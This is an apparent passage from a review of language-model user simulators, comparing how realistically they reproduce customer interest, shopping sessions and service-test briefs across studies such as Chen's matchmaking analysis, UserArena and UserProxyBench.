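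In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) looked for errors of this kind in sales conversations from a Chinese matchmaking service. At several points in 374 conversations, a simulator read the real exchange so far and wrote the customer's next message. A language model then rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

| Simulator | Average error, customers who didn't buy | Average error, customers who bought |
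|---|---|---|
| Given the customer's profile | +0.40 | +0.09 |
| Also told that it may lose interest | +0.10 | −0.19 |

A positive error means that the simulated customers were too interested. For example, one real customer wrote "Busy", but the simulated one asked about the price. Telling the simulator that it could lose interest brought the average error across all customers close to zero but hardly changed the gap between the two groups. Chen concludes that the simulator had learned to show less interest but not to identify which customers should be less interested.

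The overall error is good evidence that the first simulator made customers too interested. The gap between the groups is weaker evidence of a fault, because even a perfect simulator could produce one. Suppose that, after identical conversations, half the customers say they are busy and never buy, and the other half ask the price and buy. A simulator given only the conversation should produce the price question half the time in both groups. Its customers would then seem too interested compared with the real non-buyers and not interested enough compared with the real buyers, which is the pattern in the second row.

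### From single actions to whole sessions

Small errors in single-step predictions can also produce unrealistic sessions. Suppose real shoppers have a 10% chance of leaving at each step, so their sessions average 10 actions. A simulator that always takes the most probable action would never leave, even though it would be right about staying or leaving 90% of the time. A simulator with a 5% chance of leaving at each step would have sessions twice as long as real ones on average. Yet its average log probability for staying or leaving would be −0.35, only slightly worse than the −0.33 of a simulator that uses the correct 10%.

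A simulator therefore also needs a live test, which measures how closely its sessions resemble real ones, not whether it buys something. *UserArena* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) builds both kinds of test from 64,729 sessions on a large Asian shopping platform. It compares nine simulators based on the same 2-billion-parameter model, five of which appear below.

| Simulator | Step accuracy on recordings (%) | Error in average session length (actions) | Difference in how sessions end |
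|---|---|---|---|
| OPTD | 32.0 | 1.7 | 0.04 |
| Customer-R1 | 31.1 | 2.9 | 0.28 |
| STA | 29.0 | 1.8 | 0.15 |
| Shop-R1 | 19.0 | 3.7 | 0.27 |
| SimUSER | 16.8 | 9.3 | 0.07 |

The last column compares how often each ending occurs in real and simulated sessions, and zero means the frequencies are identical. OPTD, the team's own method, did best on all three measures. Customer-R1 matched more recorded actions than STA, but its live sessions were less realistic in both length and endings. SimUSER's mix of endings was realistic, but its sessions were far from the right length.

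Across all nine simulators, higher step accuracy correlated with smaller errors in session length (Spearman 0.77) and, less strongly, with realistic endings (0.52). Without the best and worst simulators, the second correlation is close to zero.

Zhao and colleagues also checked whether the simulators could predict the result of a real randomised trial, in which the platform had measured how click rates differed between two ways of ranking products. Every simulator they tested predicted the direction of the change correctly. OPTD reproduced 71% of the real effect, STA 30% and Customer-R1 19%. GPT-6-Sol, a much larger general-purpose model, predicted an effect 58% too large. A single trial can't show how often a simulator would choose the better of two ranking systems.

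Some newer simulators try to plan ahead. Before choosing an action, *ShopMind* (2026) simulates what the shopper might think and do next, then uses a model trained on real sessions to help judge which choice is most realistic.

### Following a brief and resembling a person

A language model that plays the customer in a test of a service agent must instead follow a brief, so that every agent faces the task the researchers intended. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) measured how well seven such models did this on 375 service tasks, with GPT-5.5 as the agent throughout.

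For each task, a language model turned the customer's brief and general instructions into about six criteria, such as not giving information before the agent asks for it. The User Fidelity Score is the share of conversations in which the simulated customer meets every criterion. Scores ranged from 60% for GPT-5.4-mini to 86% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Requiring every criterion is strict, since a model that met each of six criteria 95% of the time would score only about 74% if its mistakes were independent.

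The agent's success is a poor guide to whether the simulated customer followed the brief. In 24.4% of the conversations where the agent succeeded, the customer broke at least one rule. The most common fault was giving information too early, as when one customer opened with a name and phone number before the agent had asked for either. Such disclosures lowered the agent's success rate by only about four points on average. In successful conversations, however, they coincided with about one fewer tool call by the agent, so the test had become easier in a way the success rate didn't reflect.

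The fidelity score has its own errors because a language model also assigns it. In 54 telecoms conversations, the customer failed to take an action that the task required, such as changing a phone setting. The grader still passed 23 of those conversations on every criterion.

Even a perfect score for following instructions wouldn't make a simulated customer realistic. Many real people would give their name and number at once, even though this breaks the brief. Real people also sometimes abandon their goal, but as Chen points out, the simulated customer in τ-bench ends the conversation only when its assigned goal is met. It can therefore be useless for predicting how many shoppers will leave without buying.
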